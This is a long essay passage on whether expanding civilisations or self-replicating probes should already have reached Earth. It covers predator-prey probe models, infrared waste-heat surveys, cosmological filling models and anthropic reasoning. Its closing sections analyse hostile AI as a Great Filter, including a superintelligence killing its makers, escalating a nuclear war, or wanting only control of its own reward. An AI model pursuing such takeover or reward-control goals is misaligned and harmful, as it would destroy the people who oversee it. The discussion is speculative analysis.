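R and P are the numbers of prey and predators in thousands, and K is the most prey a star system can support. The prey multiply at a rate b_R when there is plenty of room, and d_R measures how quickly predators destroy them. The predators multiply by eating prey, at a rate set by b_P, and die at the rate d_P. Forgan added terms for probes arriving from neighbouring stars and leaving for them.

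In his standard case, both populations rose and fell with a period of about 9 million years before settling down. When he made travel between stars much rarer, settling down took 200 to 400 million years. Letting resources or travel rates vary from star to star could keep the oscillations going, but large numbers of prey still survived. He concluded that predation does not reduce the probe population enough to explain why we see none.

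Forgan's predators are quite effective in the standard case, removing 95 per cent of the prey. If we ignore traffic between stars, the predator population is steady only when b_P R = d_P. Forgan set both rates to 1, so R is also 1, which means 1,000 prey around each star, compared with 20,000 without predators. But the Hart-Tipler conjecture depends on whether any probes are here, and 1,000 in every system are nearly as hard to explain away as 20,000.

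Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that Forgan's predators can reproduce only by eating other probes. Unlike a fox, which can't live on grass, a probe that preys on other probes can probably still mine asteroids. They therefore added a term that lets predators multiply without prey. In the revised model, the predators drive the original probes to extinction and multiply almost as fast as the originals would have, so the galaxy still fills with probes, and these are more dangerous.

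Predators would also have trouble catching the leading probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that a predator appears somewhere behind the frontier and has to stop and copy itself just as its prey do, so the region it occupies always stays smaller. That argument assumes infinite space. In a real galaxy, the frontier eventually reaches the edge and the predators can catch up, but by then the prey have visited every system, including ours.

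### Empty systems and a living Earth

A civilisation can expand into an empty system without harming anyone. Korhonen points out that a civilisation capable of long interstellar voyages must be able to recycle nearly everything it uses. It may also find asteroids and gas giants more attractive than a planet like the Earth. Destroying a species that can never threaten it would not make it safer, and might leave survivors or witnesses who later become a threat. Once the empty systems run out, settlers have more reason to fight, but Korhonen thinks their closest competitors would be members of their own species, who want the same habitats.

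Peaceful settlers could still do great harm. Brin thinks a technological species would usually stop another from evolving on the same planet, unless it left large areas wild or deliberately helped the local animals become intelligent. If settlers had taken over the Earth 100 million years ago, we would probably not exist.

Earth has had life for more than 3.5 billion years, so nobody has thoroughly sterilised it in that time. We can therefore rule out killers who destroy life on every living planet and set out long enough ago to have reached them all, which would take about 300 million years with Tipler's slow rockets. We can't rule out killers who miss some planets, who set out recently, or who ignore microbes and animals and attack only technology. We also can't rule out conquerors in distant parts of the galaxy who haven't reached us.

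The Earth's long survival is weak evidence that killers of life are rare, because we could not have observed a sterilised Earth. If killers had wiped out life on 999 of every 1,000 living planets, any observers who evolved later would live on one of the surviving planets and find a long, unbroken history of life there. Old living planets around other stars would be much better evidence, because our existence doesn't depend on whether those planets survived.

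## What the empty sky shows about expansion

Hart and Tipler based their conclusion on the solar system alone. Astronomers have since looked for signs of expansion in other galaxies, and several researchers have calculated how far civilisations could have spread through the universe by now. Their results help show how rare expansion would have to be for the sky to look as empty as it does.

### Probes nearby

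Nobody has thoroughly searched the solar system for probes, though Tipler treated their absence as a fact. Freitas looked only at some places near the Earth and Moon. A ten-metre probe in the asteroid belt would be very hard to see from Earth, and if a telescope did pick it up, it would probably look like a small asteroid, just a speck of light. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) mentions a proposal by Davies and Wagner to search images of the Moon's surface, where finding a single piece of alien technology would be decisive.

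Suppose the searches so far had a 1 per cent chance of finding a probe if one were here. Someone who initially put the probability of a probe at 50 per cent should lower it only to 49.7 per cent after the searches found nothing. If the searches had a 90 per cent chance of finding it, the probability would fall to 9 per cent. We are probably much closer to the first case, so the absence of known probes is only weak evidence that there are none.

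### Waste heat from other galaxies

Probes in other galaxies are too far away to look for, but a civilisation that uses enough energy should be visible from a great distance. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that a civilisation that collects starlight must eventually give off the energy as heat. Astronomers call a swarm of collectors around a star a Dyson sphere. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would be dimmer than normal in visible light and brighter in the infrared.

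Searching for a civilisation's waste heat requires few assumptions about what aliens want. Wright and colleagues assume only conservation of energy, the laws of thermodynamics, and the impossibility of travelling much faster than light. A civilisation could use its energy for computing, war or art, and the heat would look the same. In 2014 Wright's team announced the Ĝ survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies) to search for this heat with WISE, an infrared space telescope.

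The survey's first large result came in 2015, from about 100,000 extended sources in the WISE catalogue. It could rule out only galaxies whose inhabitants captured more than roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the galaxy's starlight. Dust also absorbs starlight and gives off infrared, so a dusty galaxy with many young stars can have the same colours as one full of Dyson spheres.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, reported much lower limits for 19,617 galaxies. Their limits are maximums because they counted all of a galaxy's light in the relevant infrared bands as possible waste heat. For a galaxy as bright as ours, the typical maximum is 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of the starlight, depending on the temperature of the collectors. They concluded that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies could be producing waste heat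 at around room temperature equal to 21 per cent or more of the starlight of a galaxy as bright as ours.

That conclusion seems too strong. They based it only on the roughly 18,600 galaxies whose maximum was below the 21 per cent threshold. A galaxy that produced that much waste heat would be too bright to fall below the threshold, so it would be among the thousand or so they left out. They had also removed galaxies with the colours of a starburst or a feeding black hole, although they acknowledged that a galaxy full of Dyson spheres might have those colours too. Their data do rule out that much waste heat in about 95 per cent of the galaxies they kept, which is still a useful result.

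The latest limits come from the fifth Ĝ paper, which Olivia Curtis, Wright and colleagues released in August 2026. They took 129 nearby galaxies with measurements in 24 wavelength bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, and modelled each galaxy's stars, dust, black hole and possible Dyson spheres together. Dyson spheres would dim the starlight as well as adding infrared, and ordinary dust would redden the light from a galaxy's gas, so the full range of wavelengths helps to distinguish the spheres from dust. They tested the model by adding simulated swarms to the data, which captured up to half of the starlight. In galaxies that had almost stopped forming stars, the model could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5 per cent.

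The light from all 129 galaxies could be explained without a swarm. In the quiet galaxies without a dominant black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight a swarm could be capturing was below 0.3 per cent. The sample is small, so the limit on galaxies in general is much looser. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

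These limits apply only to swarms warmer than about 100 degrees above absolute zero. The computers that Ćirković and Bradbury imagined at the edge of a galaxy could be much colder. In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki searched about three million galaxies for an extreme version, a galaxy completely enclosed and only slightly warmer than the background radiation. He found none, but this doesn't rule out a civilisation that leaves most of its galaxy uncovered.

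Expansion with modest energy use would be even harder to see. Humanity uses around 10¹³ watts. If each of 100 billion stars in a galaxy like ours had a civilisation using that much, together they would use 10²⁴ watts, while the galaxy's stars give off about 10³⁷. The waste heat would be one part in ten trillion of the starlight, 30 billion times less than the best typical limit. Hart's settlers or Tipler's probes could therefore occupy every one of these galaxies without any of the surveys detecting them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* similarly argues that the lack of conspicuous galaxy-wide civilisations doesn't rule out quiet expansion by machines.

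So the surveys are good evidence against civilisations that settle a whole galaxy and then keep increasing their energy use until they capture a noticeable share of its light, but the motive premise requires only that they settle the galaxy.

### How few expanders it takes to fill the universe

Tipler suggested in 1980 that expanders should have filled most of the universe by now, but he never did a calculation that allowed for the expansion of space. In June 2026 Kipping published one that he tried to keep as simple as possible. It has three inputs:

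- The spawn rate, λ, is how often expansion begins in an average galaxy.
- The front speed, u, is how fast it then spreads in every direction.
- The start time is the earliest date at which any expansion could begin.

Kipping uses "infection" to mean anything that spreads by itself and leaves a region without observers like us, such as von Neumann probes. He assumes that an infection never stalls or dies out.

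To calculate how much of the universe it fills, we pick a galaxy at random and ask how many origins are old enough and close enough for their fronts to have reached it by now. Let X be the expected number, including any origin in the galaxy itself. If origins occur independently, the chance that no front has reached the galaxy is e^(−X). The filled fraction is therefore

f = 1 − e^(−X)

Half of the universe is filled when X is about 0.69, and 99.9 per cent when X is about 6.9. A tenfold increase in the spawn rate is therefore enough to take the universe from half filled to almost completely filled.

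Kipping used two start times for expansion. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species, so if rocky planets formed very soon after the Big Bang, expansion could have begun when the universe was 4.5 billion years old. His more cautious start time is based on Kepler-444, a star with five small planets. The star is about 11 billion years old, so rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. Adding 4.5 billion years gives a start time of 7.3 billion years.

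| Front speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Origins needed to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of light speed | 4.5 billion years | One per million galaxies |
| A tenth of light speed | 7.3 billion years | One per 240,000 galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | One per billion galaxies |

We can check the first row by pretending that space doesn't expand. A front that set out 9.3 billion years ago at a tenth of light speed would now fill a sphere with a radius of 930 million light-years, which contains nearly a million galaxies. Fronts that began later fill smaller spheres, and averaged over all starting dates they contain a quarter as many, about 240,000 galaxies. With one origin per million galaxies, X is then about 0.25. Kipping's formula for this static case is

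X = (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

In this formula, n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume and T is the time since the start. The formula leaves out origins in the chosen galaxy itself, which make almost no difference here. Three of the four powers of T come from the growing volume of each sphere, and the fourth from the growing number of origins. Kipping takes n as 0.01 per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.3 million light-years) and λ as 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years. A tenth of light speed is about 31 megaparsecs per billion years. With T at 9.3 billion years, X is 0.25 and the filled fraction is 22 per cent.

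The full model gives 50 per cent because galaxies used to be closer together. At the earlier start time, distances between them were about 40 per cent of what they are now, so a front moving at the same speed passed many more galaxies in a billion years. For X to rise from 0.25 to 0.69, fronts must reach about 40 per cent further, measured by today's spacing of galaxies. The extra reach is greatest for the oldest fronts, which were already the largest.

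The result is very sensitive to speed because X depends on the cube of the speed. Tipler's slow rockets, at 0.0003 of light speed, would have travelled only about 3 million light-years in 9.3 billion years, roughly the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. At that speed, expansion between galaxies hardly matters, and half of the universe would be filled only if expanders arose independently in about half of all galaxies. The cosmological argument therefore depends on much faster probes than the ones that made expansion look cheap in Tipler's original argument.

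If fast probes are feasible, the model allows far fewer exceptions to restraint. When we considered 10,000 civilisations in our galaxy alone, each needed about a one in 14,000 chance of expanding to give an even chance that none had. If every galaxy has had 10,000 civilisations, then one expanding civilisation per million galaxies means that only one in 10 billion expands. This is close to the limit that Gerver suggested for the chance that a species would pay for Tipler's probes, so anyone who agrees with Gerver may not find it troubling. The requirement applies only to expansion that continues from one galaxy to another, but Armstrong and Sandberg estimated that continuing to other galaxies would take few additional resources.

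A very low spawn rate could mean that civilisations are rare, with one per million galaxies, and all eager to expand, or that there are a great many civilisations that almost never expand. A limit on the rate therefore doesn't explain why expansion is rare, and neither does Tipler's limit on the factors in the Drake equation.

Kipping's model counts a region as filled when it stops producing observers like us, either because someone has destroyed its inhabitants or because settlers have taken over the planets where such observers would have evolved. Settlers who kept to empty systems, or probes that stayed in asteroid belts and left living planets alone, could fill the whole universe without reducing the number of observers. Our existence therefore puts no comparable limit on this kind of peaceful expansion.

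### Why expanders might not be visible

Olson had already calculated how expansion could fill the universe in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). He used the mathematics of bubbles that form at random points and grow until they merge, as when a liquid starts to boil. Kipping describes his own model as a minimal version of Olson's. By "aggressive", Olson means that the frontier moves at a large fraction of the speed of the spacecraft, not that the civilisation is hostile.

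Olson stated his assumption that the wish to expand could come from whatever leads a species to develop its technology as far as possible. Once it has done so, it can increase its abilities only by using more resources. He also allowed that someone might start the expansion by accident, by switching on a self-improving AI with a crude goal. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), which uses a similar model, explicitly treats expansion as a means to an end and defines an expanding civilisation as one that seeks control of as many resources as possible. None of these reasons requires an inherited drive to disperse.

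Olson accepted that advanced life might usually turn inward rather than expand, and said that fast expansion had to be rare in his model to match what we see. But a few fast expanders can fill more space than a great many slow ones. If we ignore delays, the space a type of civilisation fills is proportional to how often it appears multiplied by the cube of its speed. One civilisation expanding at half the speed of light therefore fills as much space as 125,000 expanding at a hundredth of the speed of light.

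Unlike Kipping, Olson also calculated whether observers would see expansion before it reached them. In his standard scenario, probes travel at half the speed of light and take 100 million years to alter the matter they reach. Expanders would have altered about 88 per cent of the universe by now, and their work would be visible from almost everywhere else. He chose this scenario for convenience and did not regard it as the most likely one.

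In another scenario, probes travel at 94 per cent of light speed and the alterations take 800 million years. Expanders have altered 98.8 per cent of the universe by now, yet an observer in the unaltered part would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of being able to see any of the alterations.

One reason is that fast fronts arrive soon after the light from their origin. In a universe that didn't expand, a front starting a billion light-years away at half the speed of light would arrive a billion years after that light. At 94 per cent of light speed, it would arrive only 64 million years after it. Even this warning can disappear when space expands and there is a delay between probes passing a place and the place visibly changing. During the delay, places that the probes passed at slightly different times move further apart, so the edge of the visibly altered region can advance faster than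 light although no probe does.

So we can't infer from an unaltered sky that nobody is expanding. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), another paper on such models, likewise reports results consistent with both expanders that we can't observe and no expanders.

This also affects what we can learn from waste heat. The galaxies that Huang and colleagues surveyed are typically about 270 million light-years away. If one galaxy in a million starts an expansion, the starting points are on average about 1.5 billion light-years apart. An observer in an empty region of such a universe would probably find many neighbouring galaxies empty too. A front that had reached one of the surveyed galaxies would soon reach the others nearby, so the thousands of galaxies in the survey are not independent tests. Olson expected that finding fast expanders would require specialised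 observations rather than surveys of nearby galaxies.

### Grabby aliens and the hard steps

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar model to explain why we appeared so early in the history of the universe. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and keeps them unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. The model assumes that advanced life like ours does not arise independently inside those regions.

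The hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983, assumes that evolution has to get through several steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance.

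Hanson and colleagues estimated the number of hard steps from the Earth's history. If a planet completes all its hard steps in time, each step should on average take about equally long, and the habitable time left at the end should be about as long as one step. The Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Life appeared after roughly 0.4 billion years, which suggests about 12 steps, while the 1.1 billion years remaining suggest about 4. They used 6 as a middle value for their model and considered anything from 3 to 12 plausible.

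Most stars will last longer than the Sun, some about two thousand times longer. On the hard-steps model, nearly all advanced life should therefore appear long after today, unless the steps were very few and most planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable. Hanson and colleagues explained our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon occupy the universe, so species like ours can arise only before they do.

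With this model, they estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. They inferred the expansion speed from the empty sky. If grabby civilisations expanded at less than about a third of light speed, we would probably see altered regions that looked larger than the full Moon. Because we see none, they concluded that grabby civilisations, if there are any, expand at more than half the speed of light. If the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed, these civilisations could be expanding more slowly.

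Hanson and colleagues reached their estimate of 40 to 50 per cent by assuming that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby and that our date is typical of the dates when such civilisations begin. They then calculated what the universe would look like if both were true. The estimate is therefore not independent evidence that anyone expands, and somebody who doubts that any civilisation will expand between galaxies has no reason to accept it.

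They also gave little weight to what aliens might want, writing that "individual motives are mostly irrelevant" to selection effects like those in Hanson's earlier argument. That argument still requires someone to start expanding, and they allowed that only a tiny share of civilisations might ever do so.

Their results limit how large that share can be if we also expect other civilisations in our galaxy. On their middle estimates, we should expect even one other to have existed here only if more than 10,000 civilisations fail to become grabby for each one that succeeds. For us to expect one that is active now, the ratio must be above 10 million, assuming that such civilisations last a million years. (If the expansion fronts moved at half the speed of light, these ratios would be four to eight times smaller.) So if the galaxy has contained many civilisations, the chance of any one becoming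 grabby must be very low. This could be because of restraint, extinction or inability.

The hard-steps model is now in dispute. In 2021 Hanson and colleagues said they knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, proposed an alternative with no hard steps. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* describes one way this could work: complex life appeared late because the Earth's environment took a long time to become suitable for it, not because evolution needed a series of unlikely events.

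Without hard steps, the chance of intelligent life rises less steeply with time, and our early arrival is less puzzling. Kipping thinks this criticism has reduced the impact of the grabby aliens model, and he designed his own model so that it doesn't depend on any particular theory of evolution.

If Mills and colleagues are right, the silence becomes harder to explain. Hard steps would explain it simply, by making intelligent life extremely rare. If intelligent life evolves more easily, something else has to keep the number of expanders low, and restraint is one of the remaining candidates. A critic of the grabby aliens model who rejects the hard steps may therefore need a stronger theory of motives than Hanson and colleagues did.

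### What our own existence can tell us

The problem with using the Earth's long survival as evidence also applies to all these models, because nobody could observe a region that expanders had emptied of observers. How much we can learn from our existence depends on how we should reason about being one observer among many, and philosophers disagree about this.

According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some suitable class. Suppose that expanders have filled 1 per cent of one possible universe and 99.9 per cent of another, and that nobody like us can live in the filled parts. Every observer like us would be certain to live in an empty part of either universe, so finding ourselves in an empty part gives us no reason to favour one over the other. Kipping accepts that, on this assumption, our existence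 is little evidence of how much of the universe is filled, as long as it contains some observers.

The self-indication assumption gives more weight to possible universes that contain more observers like us. Kipping applies it by assuming that the number of civilisations that could arise is proportional to the spawn rate. Only those in unfilled regions survive to count, so the number of observers is proportional to

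λ(1 − f) = λe^(−kλ)

where k is a constant for a given speed and start time, and kλ is the same quantity as X. If the spawn rate is very low, hardly anyone evolves. If it is very high, expanders leave hardly any room. The table shows the relative weight at different rates.

| X | Filled fraction | Relative weight, Xe^(−X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.090 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.368 |
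| 3 | 95% | 0.149 |
| 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.007 |

The weight is greatest when X is 1, which gives a filled fraction of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. The weight alone doesn't give the probability that expanders have filled 63 per cent of the universe, because we still have to multiply each weight by how plausible we thought that spawn rate was beforehand.

The peak also depends on what we are uncertain about. Kipping's assumption is reasonable if the spawn rate is uncertain mainly because we don't know how often intelligent life evolves. If we are uncertain about motives instead, a higher spawn rate means only that more civilisations expand, not that more exist. Suppose that two universes would produce the same number of civilisations if nobody interfered, but X is 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second because civilisations there hardly ever want to expand. Expanders leave room for 37 per cent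 of the potential observers in the first universe and 99 per cent in the second. The self-indication assumption then favours the second universe by 2.7 to 1.

If both are uncertain, the assumption favours a universe with many civilisations that rarely expand. Hanson and colleagues similarly note that it favours a higher ratio of quiet civilisations to grabby ones. Kipping responds to this kind of possibility by arguing that a crowded universe seems to conflict with the silence, so something probably suppresses observers, and that expansion is a plausible candidate. But many quiet civilisations would conflict with the silence only if we should have noticed them by now, and he acknowledges that astronomers have searched very little of the sky for signals.

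### What remains of the inference

Whether the absence of visitors is good evidence that nobody else arose depends on what visitors would have done to us.

Suppose peaceful expanders had put probes around 99 per cent of stars and left living planets alone. Observers like us could have evolved at nearly all of those stars, so 99 per cent of such observers would have a probe in their system. If we could be sure that our system had no probe, this would be strong evidence against such expanders. If hostile expanders had instead filled 99 per cent of the universe and left no observers there, everyone like us would live in the remaining 1 per cent and see no visitors, as we do. On the self-sampling assumption, the absence of visitors would therefore not count against hostile expanders. The self-indication assumption would count against them if they left very few observers, but not simply because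 they were common.

Our failure to find visitors can count against peaceful expanders whether or not we accept the self-sampling assumption, because we could have lived alongside them and seen them. Our existence supports limits on expanders who remove observers only if we reject that assumption. This is nearly the reverse of what Kipping's thresholds seem to imply, since they look like limits on expanders who remove observers.

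Observing distant galaxies partly avoids the problem, since our existence doesn't depend on what has happened in them. Wright and colleagues pointed out that expanders might be common in the universe even if we could only have evolved in a galaxy without them, and that astronomers could test this by looking at other galaxies. Later searches count against expanders being common, at least those that capture a lot of starlight and spread slowly enough for us to see them before they arrive. For less conspicuous civilisations, the most useful evidence would come from the solar system, where a thorough search of the Moon and the asteroid belt could show whether Tipler was right that there are no probes here.

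## Whether hostile AI could explain the silence

Hart and Tipler took the absence of visitors as a sign that nobody else had ever arisen. But civilisations might arise often and still never visit us if something destroys nearly all of them before they spread. Several writers have suggested that AI does this, and they usually present it as a candidate for Hanson's Great Filter, the barrier between dead matter and a visibly expanding civilisation.

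Hanson pictured a chain of steps from a lifeless planet through simple life, complex life and technology to settling the galaxy. If nobody has reached the end, at least one step must be very hard. *The Great Filter*, a 2026 review by Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra that shares the title of Hanson's essay, goes through his numbers. He proposed about nine hard steps in biology, plus a suitable star and planet at the start and avoiding self-destruction at the end. If each of these eleven steps has a 1 per cent chance of success, a star system has a 10⁻²² chance of completing them all. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, so we should expect roughly one success.

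If the hardest steps are behind us, we have already been lucky and may have an easy future, but if they are ahead, we will probably fail. Bostrom therefore hoped that probes would find no life on Mars, because life that had begun there independently would suggest that the early steps are easy and the filter is still to come.

### Garrett's estimate

Bailey (2023) raised the possibility in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, a paper aimed at the intelligence community. The astronomer Garrett (2024) discussed it in more detail in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, published in the journal *Acta Astronautica*.

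Garrett describes two ways in which AI could end a civilisation. Rival groups might put it in charge of weapons, and its fast decisions could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and their machines. Or a superintelligent AI that no longer needs its makers might regard them as a nuisance that uses energy and space, and release a deadly virus. A species with settlements on several planets would be safer, because the others could survive the loss of one and learn from it. But Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement away from the Earth may take many decades or centuries. He expects other civilisations to develop in the same order, and so to meet disaster while they still live on only one planet.

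From this he concludes that a civilisation broadcasts for only about 100 to 200 years. He puts that lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year. For the chances of life, intelligence and technology he uses a combined value of 0.1, which he calls highly optimistic. The number of civilisations broadcasting in the galaxy at any one time is then

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

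or one to two. Garrett says this is consistent with the failure of radio searches to find anyone.

The lifetime is a guess about how quickly AI and space travel develop, based on one civilisation that has not yet met the disaster. The failed searches do little to support this estimate. Garrett says that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, so the searches could have missed civilisations that last much longer. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) also connects accelerating technology with a narrow window for detection. Garrett also notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the chances of life, intelligence and technology. If they are right, the galaxy would be quiet even without AI.

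The estimate faces a bigger difficulty when applied to the Hart-Tipler conjecture. Garrett's numbers imply that a new civilisation appears every century, or about 100 million over the galaxy's 10 billion years. Only the one or two broadcasting now matter to a radio search, but any of the 100 million could have started something that spread. For at least an even chance that none did, each civilisation's chance of doing so would have to be below about one in 140 million.

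### An AI would be as visible as its makers

A superintelligent AI that killed its makers would still exist, and it might spread between the stars to gather resources, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts. We would then have as much reason to expect its probes here as those of its makers, so the absence of probes would still need an explanation.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for unfriendly AI) quotes Hanson's parenthetical remark that the disaster ahead of us "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". According to the post, if AIs had regularly destroyed civilisations like ours and then expanded, we would see them spreading, or they would already have destroyed us too. The researcher Katja Grace had made a similar argument in 2010 in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. She reasoned that if AI explosions usually follow from a position like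 ours, and anyone else had been in that position, an AI would already have reorganised our part of the universe.

One reader of the post on unfriendly AI (UFAI) doubted that anybody had ever seriously argued that hostile AI could explain the silence. It would do so only if all robotic civilisations declined to colonise the galaxy, which is no easier to believe than that all biological civilisations decline.

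Garrett says that machines that outlive their makers would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the lack of civilisations spanning whole star systems or galaxies as further evidence of a filter, and concludes that biological and machine civilisations both die. That makes sense after a nuclear war, but he gives no reason why a superintelligence that had just defeated its makers should die as well. Wilman and colleagues, in *The Great Filter*, likewise find the implications for the Fermi paradox "less clear-cut" than the danger to humanity, and regard any threat such an AI might pose to itself as more speculative.

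The reply holds even if an AI could fill the galaxy with probes too small for our telescopes to detect. The AI's makers could have sent the same probes, so we would not need a disaster to explain why we see nobody.

The table sorts the possibilities by what happens to the makers and what the AI does afterwards.

| | The AI expands | The AI stays at home or dies out |
|---|---|---|
| The makers die, or the AI absorbs or controls them | The AI spreads instead of its makers, so there is still an expander to account for. | Nobody is left who would spread. AI explains the silence. |
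| The makers survive and stay free | The AI spreads, perhaps with its makers. | The makers can still spread, or build another AI that does. |

Hostile AI is a sufficient explanation for the silence only if it eliminates or takes control of its makers and then stays in its home system. It would also have to limit its energy use, because astronomers might notice the waste heat if it surrounded its star with collectors.

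This would also have to happen almost every time. Suppose that AI destroys 99 per cent of civilisations and that 99 per cent of those AIs stay at home. About 98 per cent of civilisations then leave nothing that could spread. Of Garrett's 100 million civilisations, that leaves about 2 million, each with either an expanding AI or living makers who might expand. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, rejects nuclear war and global warming as filters because they would leave too many exceptions. He allows that hostile AI might in theory leave few enough, but finds it hard to believe that it would destroy almost every advanced civilisation.

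AI could still be a small part of the filter. If only one civilisation in a hundred got past AI and went on to expand, AI would account for one of Hanson's eleven steps, and other causes would have to account for the remaining ten.

### What could keep a lethal AI at home

An AI that killed its makers for their resources, or to stop them from building a rival, would have similar reasons to spread beyond its home planet. Other planets have resources too, and rivals might arise there. An AI with aims modest enough to ignore other star systems might also leave its makers alone.

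A hostile AI might have a narrow task that happens to be fatal. A reader of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagined telling an AI to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. The AI could stimulate the pleasure centres of everyone's brains, work out how to blow up the Sun, and then shut itself down because its task was complete. Another reader objected that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would send out probes in case something went wrong, such as aliens restoring the Sun. A third pictured humans finding an alien probe sent back to confirm that a star had really exploded ten thousand years ago.

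An AI that put a small penalty on effort would skip that trip, much as the paperclip maker would stop after thirteen checks. But its designers would have to build in the penalty, or training would have to produce it by luck. One reader suggested that an AI which left the stars alone would probably be an attempt at a friendly one, whose designers had limited its ambitions but failed to protect themselves. That could happen on some planets, but it is harder to see why it would happen on nearly all of them, since different civilisations would give their AIs different tasks. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence wouldn't lead the AIs to the same goals either.

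A tendency produced by the training method would be a better candidate explanation for the silence. If most civilisations train AI by rewarding it, most of their AIs might end up wanting only to control their own reward, and have little use for other stars. This would explain the silence only if the AIs also believed they could guard the reward safely from home.

In a 2026 article, Popov proposed rationality as another shared reason to stay put, arguing that humans want to conquer space partly for prestige and that a rational AI would not bother. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts the point about prestige but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge, or to observe rare biospheres, could have good reason to send out quiet probes. The paper also accepts that AI may destroy some civilisations early,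 as Garrett fears, but argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation that survived long enough to have autonomous industry in space would send out nothing at all.

AIs might instead destroy themselves along with their makers, for instance in a war between rival systems. But wars often have winners, so this could explain the silence only if a machine that can rebuild almost never survives. An AI with a task to finish would also try to avoid such a war.

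The AI in Garrett's nuclear war is probably the most plausible candidate. It can launch missiles but can't run a power station or make spare parts, so it stops working soon after its makers die. We don't need to assume anything about its goals to explain why it never expands.

However, the AI in that case only starts the war, and the weapons would have to kill everyone to explain the silence. If a few thousand survivors could repopulate a planet, as Korhonen thinks, most such wars would only delay a civilisation. Some species might also settle a second planet before they build dangerous AI, perhaps because they have a habitable one nearby. If one civilisation in a million escaped for reasons like these, 100 of Garrett's 100 million would survive.

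### Whether the silence should reassure us

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that if we see no expanding AIs, perhaps we are unlikely to create one. Unless we are unique, the argument goes, something will limit our growth before we have scaled up by another five to seven orders of magnitude. By this reasoning, the limit might be self-annihilation, but it can't be machines that consume resources without end. The post concludes that we have no good reason to worry about the usual AI scenarios and many good reasons to worry about the Great Filter.

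The condition that we are not unique is crucial because perhaps hardly any civilisations get as far as building AI. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives the example of a planet with a one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, where that life would then have a one in ten chance of surviving an explosion in machine intelligence. The sky would be empty because intelligent life was so rare, even though AI was also extremely dangerous to anyone who built it.

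Many civilisations may also build AIs that rarely expand into space. This would be good news if the AIs were harmless, but an AI that doesn't expand could still kill its makers.

Hostile AIs may have filled large parts of the universe, and we could have evolved only where they hadn't yet arrived. We would also get hardly any warning of AIs that expanded very fast, as in Olson's model. A reader of the UFAI post objected that if such AIs were common, most civilisations with an empty sky would live much earlier than we do, before the AIs had taken most of the space. That counts somewhat against the idea, although we don't know how late we are compared with other civilisations.

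We can't tell from the silence which of these is true, even if we consider only the first two. The expected number of expanding AIs in our galaxy is the number of star systems, about 10¹¹, multiplied by the chance that a system produces a civilisation and by the chance that such a civilisation ends in an expanding AI. If those chances are one in a trillion and 90 per cent, we should expect 0.09 expanding AIs. If they are one in a thousand and one in a billion, we should expect 0.1. The probability that the galaxy has no expanding AI would be about 91 per cent in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, but the chance of our own civilisation ending in one would be 90 per cent in the first case and one in a billion in the second.

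The silence counts against good futures as much as bad ones. If civilisations usually kept control of their AI and settled the galaxy with its help, we should have seen them too. The table below starts with a 40 per cent chance that civilisations usually end in an expanding hostile AI, a 40 per cent chance that they usually survive and expand, and a 20 per cent chance that they almost never produce anything that expands. The last two columns show how these chances should change after we find an empty sky, assuming that we would certainly notice expanders if civilisations were common and would see none if they were rare.

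| What usually happens to civilisations | Before | After, if we thought civilisations 50% likely to be common | After, if we thought them 90% likely to be common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile AI replaces them and expands | 40% | 33% | 14% |
| They survive and expand | 40% | 33% | 14% |
| Nothing expands | 20% | 33% | 71% |

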